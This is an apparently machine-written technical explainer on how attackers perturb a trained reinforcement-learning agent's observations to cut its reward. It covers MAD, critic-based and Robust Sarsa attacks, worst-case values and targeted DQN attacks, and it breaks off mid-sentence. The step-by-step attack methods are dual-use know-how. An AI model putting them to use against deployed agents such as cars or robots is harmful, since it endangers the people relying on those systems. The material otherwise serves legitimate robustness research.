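# Value estimation for adversarial attacks on trained reinforcement learning policies

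## Policies, value functions and attacks on what an agent observes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. The policy is usually a neural network, and a change to the network's input that a person would hardly notice can change its output completely. The input may be a camera image, a set of joint angles or a GPS reading. Someone who can tamper slightly with it can make a well-trained agent act badly without altering the agent or its surroundings.

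The attacker still has to decide which alteration to make, since many are possible at every moment and most do little harm. A natural way to choose is to estimate how much future reward the agent would lose by taking each action that an alteration could trigger. Functions that estimate future reward are called value functions. Agents learn them for their own training, so an attacker may be able to reuse one, though it may not work well.

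### States, rewards and values

The formal setting is the Markov decision process, written (S, A, R, p, γ). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R is the reward for that transition, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks a single action in each state and is written a = π(s).

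The agent's aim is a high return, the discounted sum of rewards from now on:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. An agent that earns 1 at every step forever has a return of 100.

Two functions describe what return to expect. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward when the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Both satisfy recursive equations, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give among the foundations of their survey of attacks. Here a′ is an action that the policy selects in s′:

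V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Q(s,a) = E[r + γQ(s′,a′)]

Q(s,a) is useful to an attacker because the action a can be one that the policy would never choose. The gap between V(s) and Q(s,a) is the expected return the agent loses by taking one wrong action and then behaving normally.

### Sarsa and Q-learning

A learner has to estimate these values from experience. It could wait for each episode to end and average the returns. Temporal-difference learning is quicker off the mark: after every step it compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for what comes next, and moves the old estimate a little towards that sum. The gap between the two is the temporal-difference error, δ. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out the errors of two classic methods side by side:

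Sarsa: δ = r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Q-learning: δ = r + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a)

In Sarsa, a′ is the action that the agent actually took next. The algorithm is named after the data used in one update: s, a, r, s′, a′. The estimate therefore settles on the value of the policy that generated the data, including any poor actions it takes. Q-learning instead uses the highest-valued next action, whatever the agent actually did, and *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its result as an approximation of the optimal action value regardless of the policy followed. Sarsa is therefore usually called on-policy and Q-learning off-policy, as in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

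The teaching page *Temporal Difference Learning* illustrates the difference with an agent that walks along a cliff edge and moves at random one step in ten. If one of its four possible moves leads over the edge, it falls on average one step in forty. With a penalty of 100 for falling, each step along the edge has an expected loss of 2.5. Sarsa's values include this loss, but Q-learning's don't, because they are based on the best next move, which never goes over the edge.

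An attack on a trained policy should use the Sarsa kind of value. The policy no longer changes and may be far from optimal, so the attacker needs to estimate the reward that this particular policy will collect after a bad action. The Robust Sarsa attack trains its own value function for this purpose.

### What DQN, DDPG and PPO leave behind

Three training algorithms account for most of the agents in this literature, and they leave different networks behind.

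DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network. It suits tasks with few actions, such as the buttons of an Atari game. The network takes an observation and outputs one number per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. The Q network is therefore the policy, and the agent can't run without it.

DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) handles continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, which can't all be listed. It trains a policy network that outputs one action and a second network, the critic, that estimates Q(s,a). Training uses the critic to find which direction to shift the action to increase this estimate.

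PPO (proximal policy optimization) also handles continuous actions, but its policy network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which the agent samples its action. Its critic learns only V(s), so no network in a PPO agent takes an action as input and returns a value. An attacker therefore has no network that estimates how much a given wrong action would reduce the agent's return.

DDPG and PPO use a critic to train the policy network. After training, the policy network runs alone, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), so deleting the critic would not change anything the agent does.

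### The true state stays as it is

Zhang and colleagues formalized the attack setting as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, a form that much later work uses. At each step the environment is in a true state s, the attacker shows the agent some other state ŝ, and the agent takes the action π(ŝ). The environment then transitions from s, because the attack changes only what the agent observes. In their example, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS reading, turns where it should not, and hits a wall.

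In a robust Markov decision process, the environment itself may respond worse than expected, and in a two-player game, an opponent acts on the environment directly. An attacker who perturbs observations can affect the environment only through the agent's own action. If π(ŝ) equals π(s), the perturbation has no effect, however odd ŝ looks. The attacker also can't do any harm at a step where no permitted ŝ triggers a harmful action.

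"Permitted" needs a definition, since an attacker who could show the agent anything at all would make the problem trivial. The perturbation set B(s) contains the observations that the attacker may show in place of s. In most experiments it contains every ŝ that differs from s by at most ε in each coordinate:

B(s) = {ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every i}

Limits of this general type came from research on image classifiers, and *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found them in most work on observation attacks. The limits are small. For Atari games, Zhang and colleagues used ε = 1/255, or one brightness level, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. For the simulated walking robots in their PPO experiments, they used 0.05 or 0.075 on normalised readings.

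Some papers, such as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The two kinds of radius are not directly comparable. For example, Humanoid, a simulated robot, has 376 state coordinates, so a perturbation of the full 0.075 in each has a Euclidean length of about 1.45.

### One attack step

Even a small B(s) contains far too many candidates to try one by one, so the attacker searches with gradients. This requires a loss, a number that falls as the resulting action gets worse for the agent. The search runs as follows.

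1. Set ŝ equal to s.
2. Pass ŝ through the policy, compute the loss of the resulting action, and work out by backpropagation how the loss responds to each coordinate of ŝ.
3. Move ŝ a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Under a per-coordinate limit, attackers commonly keep only the sign of each gradient component, so that every coordinate moves by the same amount η.
4. Project: bring any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from s back to the edge of its range.
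5. Repeat from 2, K times in all, and hand the final ŝ to the agent.

If η = ε/K, the search cannot leave the set. For example, with ε = 0.05 and ten rounds, each round moves a coordinate by 0.005. The attacker runs all the rounds within one time step of the task, then starts again at the next true state.

This is projected gradient descent, or PGD. With K = 1 and the sign rule, it becomes the fast gradient sign method, which Huang and colleagues used to attack Atari agents. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) credits them with first exposing the weakness in deep reinforcement learning. More rounds generally find more damaging observations, but because neural networks are not convex, any such search can stop at a local optimum even when B(s) contains a more damaging observation.

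Most of the attacks differ in the loss they use. A critic attack uses Q(s, π(ŝ)), the estimated value of taking, in the true state s, the action the policy chooses when it observes the perturbed state ŝ.

### What the attacker needs to know

Step 2 backpropagates through the policy network, so the attacker needs access to the network's weights. Researchers call an attacker with this access white-box, and most published results assume one.

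An attacker without the weights may still be able to submit observations and see the resulting actions. The attacker can then approximate the gradient by changing one coordinate at a time, which for Humanoid takes 376 extra queries in every round of the search. Alternatively, the attacker can train a substitute network and attack that, in the hope that the same perturbation also works on the original. Behzadan and Munir did this against DQN, using a surrogate Q network. According to Xu and colleagues, the DQN agent was still learning during the attack, so it was not quite an attack on a finished policy.

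An attacker who can only watch the agent is even weaker. Such an attacker can still learn the policy's action values with Sarsa from the observed states, actions and rewards, and Zhang and colleagues note that they could then attack the agent by altering its actions directly. Altering observations is harder. The attacker can use the action values to identify a harmful action, but needs a gradient through the policy to find the ŝ that triggers it, and would first have to train an imitation of the policy on the recorded behaviour.

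### Attacks without any estimate of future reward

Before crediting a value estimate with anything, one should know what an attacker can do without it. Three simple attacks serve as yardsticks.

Random noise is the crudest attack. It draws ŝ at random from B(s) and requires no knowledge of the agent. It is usually weak because the effects of random changes to hundreds of coordinates largely cancel out, while an attack that uses the gradient chooses changes whose effects add up.

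The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, looks for the observation that changes the agent's action distribution the most. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a Gaussian policy with mean π(s) and a covariance matrix Σ that does not depend on the state, the search reduces to maximising

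(π(s) − π(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (π(s) − π(ŝ))

over ŝ in B(s). When Σ is diagonal, as in their PPO agents, this is the squared shift of each action coordinate divided by that coordinate's variance, summed. A shift counts for more where the agent normally acts with precision. For DDPG, which has no distribution, they set Σ to the identity matrix and the expression becomes plain squared distance.

The distance is at its minimum, zero, when ŝ = s, so the gradient there is also zero and step 2 has no direction to follow. MAD therefore adds random noise to each gradient step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, to move the search away from that point.

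The rationale for MAD is a theorem in the same paper. It bounds the value that a policy can lose to the worst attacker by a constant times the largest change in the policy's action distribution. This change is measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest possible reward, or about 19,800 times that reward for γ = 0.99. But at that discount no policy can lose more than 200 times the largest reward, which is the difference between receiving that reward at every step and receiving its negative at every step. So the bound is informative only when the total variation distance is about 0.01 or less. It also doesn't imply that large changes in the action distribution cause large losses.

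The usual baseline for attacks on DQN is untargeted PGD. The attacker takes the action a\* that the agent would choose in s, treats the Q network's outputs as classifier scores, and raises the cross-entropy loss for a\*. This lowers the score of a\* relative to the others until another action scores highest. The attack does not target a particular replacement, and it never compares how much return the agent would lose by taking each one.

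This attack is crude, but it ruined the ordinary DQN agents that Zhang and colleagues tested. With ten rounds and a budget of one brightness level, it cut the average score in Pong from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. It cut the score in Freeway from 34 to 0 and in BankHeist from 1,308 to 56. A value estimate cannot improve on an attack that already achieves the minimum score, so the case for using value estimates has to come from elsewhere, mainly from continuous control.

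### The largest change and the costliest change

Suppose a car is driving close to a wall on its right, with an empty lane on its left. The policy steers straight ahead. The attacker can shift the car's reading of its sideways position by up to half a metre either way. If the reading is half a metre closer to the wall, the policy steers sharply left, by 6°, because it learned in training to keep clear of walls. If the reading is half a metre further from the wall, it steers gently back to the right, by 2°.

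Take a steering variance of 1. MAD scores the left turn 36 and the right turn 4, and chooses left. The car swings into the empty lane, forfeits perhaps three steps' worth of reward, and returns. The right turn puts it into the wall. If the car earns 1 per step and γ is 0.99, driving straight on is worth 100, the left turn about 97, and the right turn nothing. An attacker with a correct Q function takes the smaller turn. (The figure of 97 holds only if the attacker leaves the car alone afterwards, which a real attacker has no reason to do.)

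Something like this seems to happen in experiments too. Zhang and colleagues attacked ordinary PPO agents that control simulated robots and averaged the reward over 50 episodes:

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (ε = 0.075) | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 |
| Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 |
| Humanoid (ε = 0.075) | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 |

MAD is very effective on Humanoid but does no better than noise on Walker2d. The Walker2d agent is still not robust. Robust Sarsa reduced its reward to 914 within the same perturbation limit, which shows that MAD missed harmful observations. The average rewards alone don't show why. Perhaps the largest changes of action were harmless, as with the car, or perhaps the noisy gradient search failed to find the largest changes.

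Distance is sometimes a good guide, though. *SAJA* (2025), which attacks teams of agents, compared four attacks that alter observations and found that the further an attack moved the agents' actions from their clean ones, the worse the agents performed, without exception. It concludes that maximising the action difference is an effective heuristic against well-trained models. The evidence is thin because it covers one team in one task, and two of the four attacks also alter the actions directly, which itself increases the difference.

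Still, there is a reason to expect the pattern. If the agent's action is the best one and Q is smooth around it, a small departure δ lowers the value by roughly ½δᵀHδ, where H measures how steeply the value falls in each direction. MAD's formula has the same form, with Σ⁻¹ in place of H. Where the two matrices are roughly proportional, an attacker loses little by ignoring value. But beside a wall, the value drops sharply on one side only, which no symmetric measure of distance can capture.

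## Which value an attacker needs to estimate

The value of 97 for swerving left into the empty lane holds only if the attacker stops after one false reading. If the attacker keeps shifting the readings, the car may drift back across the road and hit the wall a few seconds later, which would make the swerve worth much less than 97. The value of an action is therefore ambiguous unless we specify what the attacker does next.

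The clean value, V(s) or Q(s,a), is the expected return when nobody attacks at any point. The value under attack, V_ν(s), is the expected return when an attacker ν is present throughout, where ν is a rule that picks an observation ν(s) from B(s) in every true state s. The worst-case value, W(s), is the lowest value under attack that any attacker can achieve within the perturbation limit. The attacker may always show the agent the true state, so W(s) is never above V(s). V_ν(s) is never below W(s), but it can be above V(s) if the attacker chooses observations poorly.

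Clean and worst-case values can rank two policies in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues built a toy environment with three states and two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. A policy that always picks the rewarded action has a clean value of 100 at a discount of 0.99. An attacker who can show the policy any state in place of the true one can make it pick the wrong action every time, so its worst-case value is 0. A policy that picks each action with probability 0.5 in every state has a clean value of 50, and its worst-case value is also 50 because it acts the same way whatever it observes.

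### Values while the attack continues

The analysis by Zhang and colleagues covers attackers whose choice of observation depends only on the current state and does not change over time. Agent and attacker then behave together like a single ordinary policy, which takes in state s the actions that π would take in ν(s). The values of this combined policy satisfy the usual recursive equations, called Bellman equations, with one change:

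V_ν(s) = Σₐ π(a|ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV_ν(s′)]

Q_ν(s,a) = Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γ Σₐ′ π(a′|ν(s′)) Q_ν(s′,a′)]

The attacker's rule ν appears only inside π, so the transition probabilities and rewards still depend on the true state. Setting ν(s) = s gives the clean values. In the second equation the first action is fixed, so the attacker has no influence until s′.

The combination is an ordinary policy, so ordinary methods can estimate its value. Sarsa learns the clean action values from episodes without attacks, and Q_ν from episodes in which ν is active throughout. An attacker who wants Q_ν therefore has to attack while collecting the data, which is a larger commitment than watching the agent run.

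For the worst-case value, a minimum replaces the fixed rule:

W(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γW(s′)]

W appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation does not give it directly. But one can put any guess into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Zhang and colleagues prove that this operation is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together.

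Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. For a given ŝ, the rewards are the same under both guesses, and the average future values, once multiplied by γ, differ by at most γd. The totals therefore differ by at most γd. Since this holds for every ŝ, the minimum totals also differ by at most γd. Each round thus shrinks the largest difference between the guesses to at most γ times its previous size. Since the operation leaves W unchanged, every starting guess converges to W, and W is the only guess the operation leaves unchanged.

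For a small environment the whole calculation fits in a table with one entry per state.

1. Set V(s) to 0 for every state.
2. For a state s, go through every ŝ in B(s). For each one, compute the expected reward plus γ times the current entry for the next state, with the agent acting on ŝ and the environment moving from s.
3. Store the smallest result as the new V(s), and do the same for the other states.
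4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the largest change in a round falls below a chosen threshold.

With a discount of 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to cut the initial error to 1% of its size. With a discount of 0.99, guaranteeing the same reduction takes 459 rounds. A computer can easily run that many, but the method needs a complete list of states, transition probabilities and rewards, which nobody can write down for a robot with 376 continuous readings.

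### The attacker as the agent

The equation for W has the same form as the equation for an optimal policy, with a minimum in place of the maximum. Zhang and colleagues show in a lemma that this correspondence is exact. A fixed policy is part of the process that turns an observation into a next state, so one can merge it with the environment and treat the attacker as the agent of a new Markov decision process.

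The states of the new process are the true states s, and the attacker's action is the choice of ŝ. The transition probabilities average over whatever the victim might do on observing ŝ:

p̂(s′|s,ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s,a)

When the victim receives a reward r, the attacker receives −r. If several of the victim's actions could have led from s to s′, the attacker's expected reward for that transition is the average of −R(s,a,s′), weighted by the probability that each action caused it.

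A penalty enforces the perturbation limit. An attacker that chooses any ŝ outside B(s) receives a constant reward C, low enough that no later gain could make up for it. If all other rewards are between −1 and 1 and the discount is 0.99, later steps can add at most 99 to the attacker's return, while an attacker that keeps to the limit gets a return of at least −100. Any C below −199 therefore makes a violation worse for the attacker than keeping to the limit.

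The attacker's value in this process is −V_ν(s), so the standard theory of decision processes applies. Under that theory, there is a deterministic attack rule that does the most damage from every starting state. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, reach the same conclusion by treating the attacker as replacing the victim's policy with another from a permitted set. The construction also works for attackers with other aims. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) changes only the reward of the merged process to describe one attacker who maximises the victim's reward and another who maximises a separate safety cost.

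*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to an attacker who can also alter the true state, the victim's action or the reward it receives. The paper splits each time step into four substeps, one for each kind of interference, and uses a discount of γ^(1/4) so that four substeps discount as much as one original step. The merged process is only polynomially larger than the original when the rewards take finitely many values, so an attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time with a standard planning method. An attacker who knows neither can learn the attack by interacting with the victim.

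"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, so the result has little practical use when the states are images. Sun and colleagues point out that the attacker's action space is as large as the victim's state space. An Atari agent has about 18 actions, but its attacker can choose any image within the limit. A neural network can replace the table, but the resulting attacker may not be optimal.

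### What the clean value guarantees

Policy iteration is a standard method for solving a decision process. It computes the value of the current policy in every state, then switches each state to the best action according to those values, and repeats until nothing changes. Applying it to the merged process shows precisely what a critic attack does.

A critic attack with exact clean values is one round of policy iteration for the attacker, starting from no attack. The initial attacker always shows the true state, so the values under this attacker are the clean values. The improved attacker chooses, in each state s, the ŝ with the lowest expected reward plus discounted clean value of the next state. If the victim's policy is deterministic, that quantity is Q(s, π(ŝ)), the loss in the critic attack. If the victim's policy samples its actions, the attacker has to average Q(s,a) over the actions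 the victim might take on observing ŝ.

A round of policy iteration never makes the attacker worse off. In state s the true observation is among the candidates, so the lowest Q(s, π(ŝ)) is at most V(s). This lowest value counts one attacked step followed by clean behaviour. But the same inequality holds in the next state, so attacking there as well can only lower the total further, and so on for every later step. Write ν for the attacker that results. Then, in every state,

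V(s) ≥ min Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ V_ν(s) ≥ W(s)

The first two inequalities show that an exact critic attack cannot raise the expected discounted return. They also show that the attacker's forecast does not overestimate the damage, since continuing the attack does at least as much damage as the single-step attack that the clean value describes.

The last inequality allows for a much stronger attack. By the contraction argument, the lowest Q(s, π(ŝ)) exceeds W(s) by at most γ times the largest loss that any attacker could cause from any state. V_ν(s) is at most that lowest Q, so it exceeds W(s) by no more than the same amount. With a discount of 0.99, an exact critic attack is therefore guaranteed only to cause at least 1% of the possible loss in the state where the agent has most to lose. It will usually cause much more, but the clean values alone do not guarantee this.

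The clean value is exactly right only for an attacker who can tamper with a single observation. This attacker has no later attacks to plan for, so Q(s, π(ŝ)) is the return the agent will collect.

### How a measured score can still rise

An agent may score higher under a critic attack than it did before, as has happened with the critics that agents learn in training. The theorem rules this out only for exact values, and it does not rule out three other causes of a higher score.

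Discounted return can differ from the score of an episode, which experimenters usually report as a plain sum of rewards. Suppose that a false observation costs the agent 5 points immediately but leads it to earn an extra 20 points thirty steps later. At a discount of 0.9, those 20 points are worth only 0.85 now, so the attack lowers the discounted return by 4.15 but raises the episode score by 15. At a discount of 0.99, the later gain would be worth almost 15 and the attacker would not make this attack, but the same mismatch can occur over delays of several hundred steps.

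The search for ŝ may also fail. The argument holds if the search finds an observation whose action has a value no higher than that of the agent's normal action, even if it misses the true minimum. Gradient steps of fixed size don't guarantee this, because they can overshoot a local minimum of Q and end at a higher value. An attacker with exact values could restore the guarantee by comparing the final candidate with the true state and keeping whichever has the lower Q.

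Chance can also explain a rise in score under attack. Even without an attack, the scores of the ordinary Hopper agent that Zhang and colleagues tested had a standard deviation of 542 between episodes, so an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 77. If scores under attack vary as much, two averages can differ by about 200 points by chance alone. A much larger rise points to errors in the value estimate if delayed rewards in the task can't explain it and the search checks its result.

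### An example where the clean value picks the wrong action

Suppose that the agent is in state X, where its first action earns nothing, and the discount is 0.9. The attacker can trigger any of three actions:

- Action a leads to state G, which is worth 10 whatever the attacker does there.
- Action b leads to L, which is worth 6 whatever the attacker does.
- Action c leads to M, which is worth 9 if nobody interferes and 0 if the attacker does.

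Undisturbed, the agent takes a.

| Action at X | Clean value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| a, to G | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| b, to L | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 5.4 |
| c, to M | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0 |

An attacker who relies on the clean values triggers b and reduces the agent's return by 3.6. Triggering c and then attacking again at M would reduce it by the full 9. The clean estimate correctly values M at 9 for an agent that is not attacked from then on, but this attacker plans to attack again.

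A second round of policy iteration finds the better attack. The first-round attacker already interferes at M, because an observation there triggers an action with a clean value of 0. Evaluating this attacker therefore gives M a value of 0 and action c a value of 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the improvement step at X switches from b to c. A third round changes nothing. When the trap is further away, each round may extend the plan by only one state, because the attacker has no reason to push towards a state until that state has a low value. A trap that takes five successive pushes to reach can therefore need five rounds.

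Sun and colleagues prove the general point with an example of nearly the same shape, in which the attacker can only shift the probabilities of the agent's actions. From the first state the agent moves to one of two others, where it earns its reward. The first destination is better for an undisturbed agent but worse for one under attack. Suppose, for instance, that the two are worth 9 and 5.9 undisturbed, and 4 and 5.4 under attack. The agent normally goes to the first with probability 0.7, and the attacker can move this probability by 0.2 either way. An attacker who minimises clean Q steers the agent away from the first destination, for an expected return of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 5.4 = 4.7. The best attacker steers it towards the first and gets the return down to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5.4 = 4.14. (The probabilities and values are only illustrative, and the discount is 1.)

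The lemma covers any attack that minimises the clean action value in each state, whether the attacker takes Q from the agent's own critic or learns it by Robust Sarsa. Training the value function better can't remove the problem, because the function is already accurate. The lemma shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are in the tasks people care about or how much reward is at stake in them.

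Sun and colleagues call these attacks myopic, meaning that they do not plan for the future. The term fits an attack that only lowers the probability of the agent's best action. It fits slightly less well for an attack that uses Q, because Q includes every later reward, but Q still leaves out the attacker's own later moves. An attacker that relies on the clean value therefore favours states that are poor even without further attacks, such as L, over states that are good but vulnerable to them, such as M.

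An attacker can also overestimate what later perturbations can achieve. Sun and colleagues mention an attacker who ranks actions by the return they would bring if the agent then followed the worst possible policy. This ranking ignores the perturbation limit. If no permitted observation at M triggers the ruinous action, M is worth 9 even in the worst case, and b was the right choice at X after all. The worst-case value depends on both the policy and the perturbation set, so a larger ε can change which action the attacker should trigger now by changing which actions it can trigger later.

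### Exact values in a gridworld

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests whether attacks on observations work only because neural networks are sensitive to small changes of input. The test uses a gridworld small enough that the agent doesn't need a neural network. The agent starts in one cell and tries to reach a target, which gives a reward of +1 and ends the game. Several other cells are traps, which give a reward of −1 each time the agent enters one but don't end the game. The agent's exact values and optimal policy are computed by tabular policy iteration with a discount factor of 0.9.

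Without an attack, the agent walks to the target and earns its +1. The attacker can report the agent's position as one of the four neighbouring cells. An attacker computed from the merged decision process uses these small errors to steer the agent into a trap repeatedly, so the agent never reaches the target. The paper gives the agent's reward as minus infinity. This must be the undiscounted sum, because with a discount factor of 0.9, even a penalty of 1 at every step forever adds up to −10.

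Zhang and colleagues distinguish two sources of weakness on this basis. One is error in the function approximator, as when a network misclassifies an image because of faint noise. The other is intrinsic to the policy. The right action in one cell can be disastrous in the next, so an agent that acts on a false reading of its position will make mistakes however well it has learned the values. Only the second weakness can occur in the gridworld. The experiment compares an undisturbed agent with one under an optimal attack, so it doesn't show how much of the damage an attacker with clean values would have done.

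Accurate value functions, whether the agent's or the attacker's, therefore do not prevent the attack. The agent's exact clean values describe what each action is worth when its readings are true, and the policy they produce does not account for false readings.

### A bound that needs no value function

Computing W is out of reach in large environments, so it would be convenient to bound it from the policy alone. The theorem behind the maximal action difference attack does this. With TV for total variation distance,

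max over s of [V(s) − W(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

At a discount factor of 0.99, the constant α is 19,802 times the largest reward, while the greatest possible loss is 200 times the largest reward. In the three-state environment, the reliable policy loses 100 under attack, and the bound on that loss is 19,802.

For a DQN agent, the total variation distance is 1 if the observation changes the agent's action and 0 otherwise, so the bound on the loss is either zero or too large to be useful. PPO's Gaussian policies allow values in between. When the mean of the action shifts by a small amount d and the standard deviation is σ, the distance is about 0.4 d/σ. The bound drops below 200 only if every permitted observation in every state shifts the mean by at most about a fortieth of a standard deviation.

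Sharper algebra would not help much, because the bound has to hold in every environment, including some very unforgiving ones. Take an agent that earns 1 at every step until it makes one particular mistake, after which it loses 1 at every step forever. It never makes the mistake unless an attacker induces it, with probability δ per step. At a discount of 0.99 its expected loss works out at 20,000δ/(1 + 99δ). With δ = 0.01, that is already about 100 out of a possible 200. (For δ below one in ten thousand the loss slightly exceeds 19,802δ, so the published constant appears to be about 1% too small. A constant of 2/(1−γ)², or 20,000, would cover this case.)

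In an environment where the agent can easily recover from mistakes, the same δ might barely reduce the policy's return. The action probabilities are identical in both cases, so an attacker can't distinguish the cases from those probabilities alone. It also needs to estimate what happens after the wrong action.

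## Attacks that use the agent's own value network

An attacker can most easily estimate what follows a wrong action by reusing a network the agent already has. DDPG training produces a critic that estimates Q(s,a), and an attacker who has obtained the policy's weights may well have the critic's too. Kos and Song proposed using a value function to guide the search for perturbations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik et al., 2018) then developed the attack that most later papers copy, but it uses the critic to evaluate the wrong state. The same mistake occurs with agents trained with PPO, where it is harder to fix.

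### The original gradient and the corrected one

Zhang and colleagues describe the original attack on an agent in true state s roughly as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of Q(s, π(s)) with respect to s, letting s vary in both places where it appears.
2. Draw candidate observations at random along the direction that this gradient gives.
3. For each candidate ŝ, find the action π(ŝ) that it triggers, and look up Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value of that action in the true state.
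4. Show the agent the candidate with the lowest value.

Step 3 is correct, because the environment stays in s whatever the agent observes. Step 1 follows the slope of a different function, Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), which treats the false observation as if it were true. The chain rule shows the difference:

Original: ∇Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) = ∂Q/∂s + (∂Q/∂a)(∂π/∂ŝ)

Corrected: ∇Q(s, π(ŝ)) = (∂Q/∂a)(∂π/∂ŝ)

The product on the right of both lines is the effect the attacker wants: a change in the observation changes the action, and the change in the action changes the value. The extra term ∂Q/∂s is spurious. It measures how the value would change if the agent were really somewhere else, which an attacker who only alters observations cannot bring about. (The shared product also differs slightly between the two once ŝ has moved away from s, because the original evaluates ∂Q/∂a at the false state.)

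A small example shows how much harm the extra term can do. Suppose a robot with battery charge s travels at a speed a equal to the charge it reads, and that Q(s,a) = 5s − 2a. Q increases with charge and decreases with speed, so this robot drives faster than it should. The true charge is 1, which gives a speed of 1 and a value of 3. The attacker can shift the reading by 0.5 either way.

The original gradient, 5 − 2 = 3, is positive, so the attacker lowers the reading to 0.5. The robot slows down, and its value rises to 5 − 1 = 4. The corrected gradient is −2, so the attacker instead raises the reading to 1.5. The robot speeds up, and its value falls to 2.

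The random sampling in the original attack limits the damage from this mistake. Every candidate lies on the low side, where the true values run from 3 to 4, so step 4 keeps the one nearest the true reading and the attack does almost nothing. But sampling on that side can never find the reading of 1.5. With hundreds of coordinates, the two gradients will rarely be exactly opposed, but the search still covers only a single line through B(s), whose direction is set by the gradient of the wrong function.

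Zhang and colleagues drop the sampling and run the ordinary gradient search for K rounds with the corrected loss, which they found more successful.

### Where the first step goes

The corrected gradient can still be close to zero at the start of the attack, where ŝ = s. DDPG trains its policy to output the action that maximizes the critic's Q. If training has succeeded and the best action is not at the limit of what the motors can do, Q is flat around π(s), so ∂Q/∂a is close to zero there, and so is the corrected gradient. MAD has the same problem and avoids it by adding noise. In the original version of the gradient, the useful term vanishes at this point, leaving only the spurious term.

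An attacker who keeps only the sign of each gradient component will still take a full-sized first step, but its direction depends on small remaining errors in the policy and critic. Once the action has moved off the peak, later rounds can follow the downward slope of Q, but they tend to continue down the side they started on. For the car with a wall on its right, a first step that happens to produce a left turn leads down the gentle slope to a value of 97, and the search never reaches the actions that steer into the wall. Running the search several times from random observations in B(s) and keeping the result with the lowest Q would reduce this risk.

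Zhang and colleagues note that the attack also fails if the critic has learned the values poorly, or if its output changes sharply when the action changes slightly, because the gradient then gives no reliable direction. They also object on principle to measuring a policy's robustness with a network that the policy doesn't need, since two identical policies could appear to differ in robustness just because one has a better critic. Their Robust Sarsa attack avoids this by training a new value function on the finished policy.

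### DQN agents choose by value

A DQN agent's Q network is also its policy, so an attacker can use it in two ways. Q(s,·) estimates the value of each action in the true state s, and Q(ŝ,·) determines which action the agent takes when it observes the false state ŝ.

The untargeted PGD attack uses only the second set. An attack towards the lowest-valued action uses both:

1. Pass the true state s through the network and note the action with the lowest score.
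2. Treat that action as the desired label in a classification problem, and search B(s) for an observation that gives it the highest score of all.
3. Show the agent the result.

The attack can fail in step 2, because there may be no permitted observation that makes the agent choose the worst action. An attacker with enough time could then try the second-worst action, and so on. In a game with 18 actions, this takes at most 17 searches per time step.

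An attacker can repeat the mistake about states here by looking for the ŝ that minimises the highest score, max Q(ŝ,·), on the theory that a low score means a bad outcome. A false observation can lower all the scores together without changing their order, and then the agent takes the same action as it would have without the attack. This is easiest to see in a dueling DQN, a common variant that computes each action's score as a state value, which is the same for every action, plus an advantage for that action. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, note that only the advantages decide what the agent does, and their defence for these agents makes only the advantages robust.

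The scores can also underestimate how much a mistake harms the agent. Q-learning approximates the value of acting optimally from the next step on, but the attacker needs to know the return the agent will actually get. If the agent recovers badly from a mistake, that return will be lower than the network's estimate.

### Greedy worst-case evaluation

Oikarinen and colleagues also propose Greedy Worst-Case Reward, a test that does not require searching for perturbed observations. It relies on verification methods that compute, for a given network and ε, lower and upper bounds on each output over the whole perturbation set. The simplest such method replaces each input with a range and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer.

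At every step of an episode, the test does the following:
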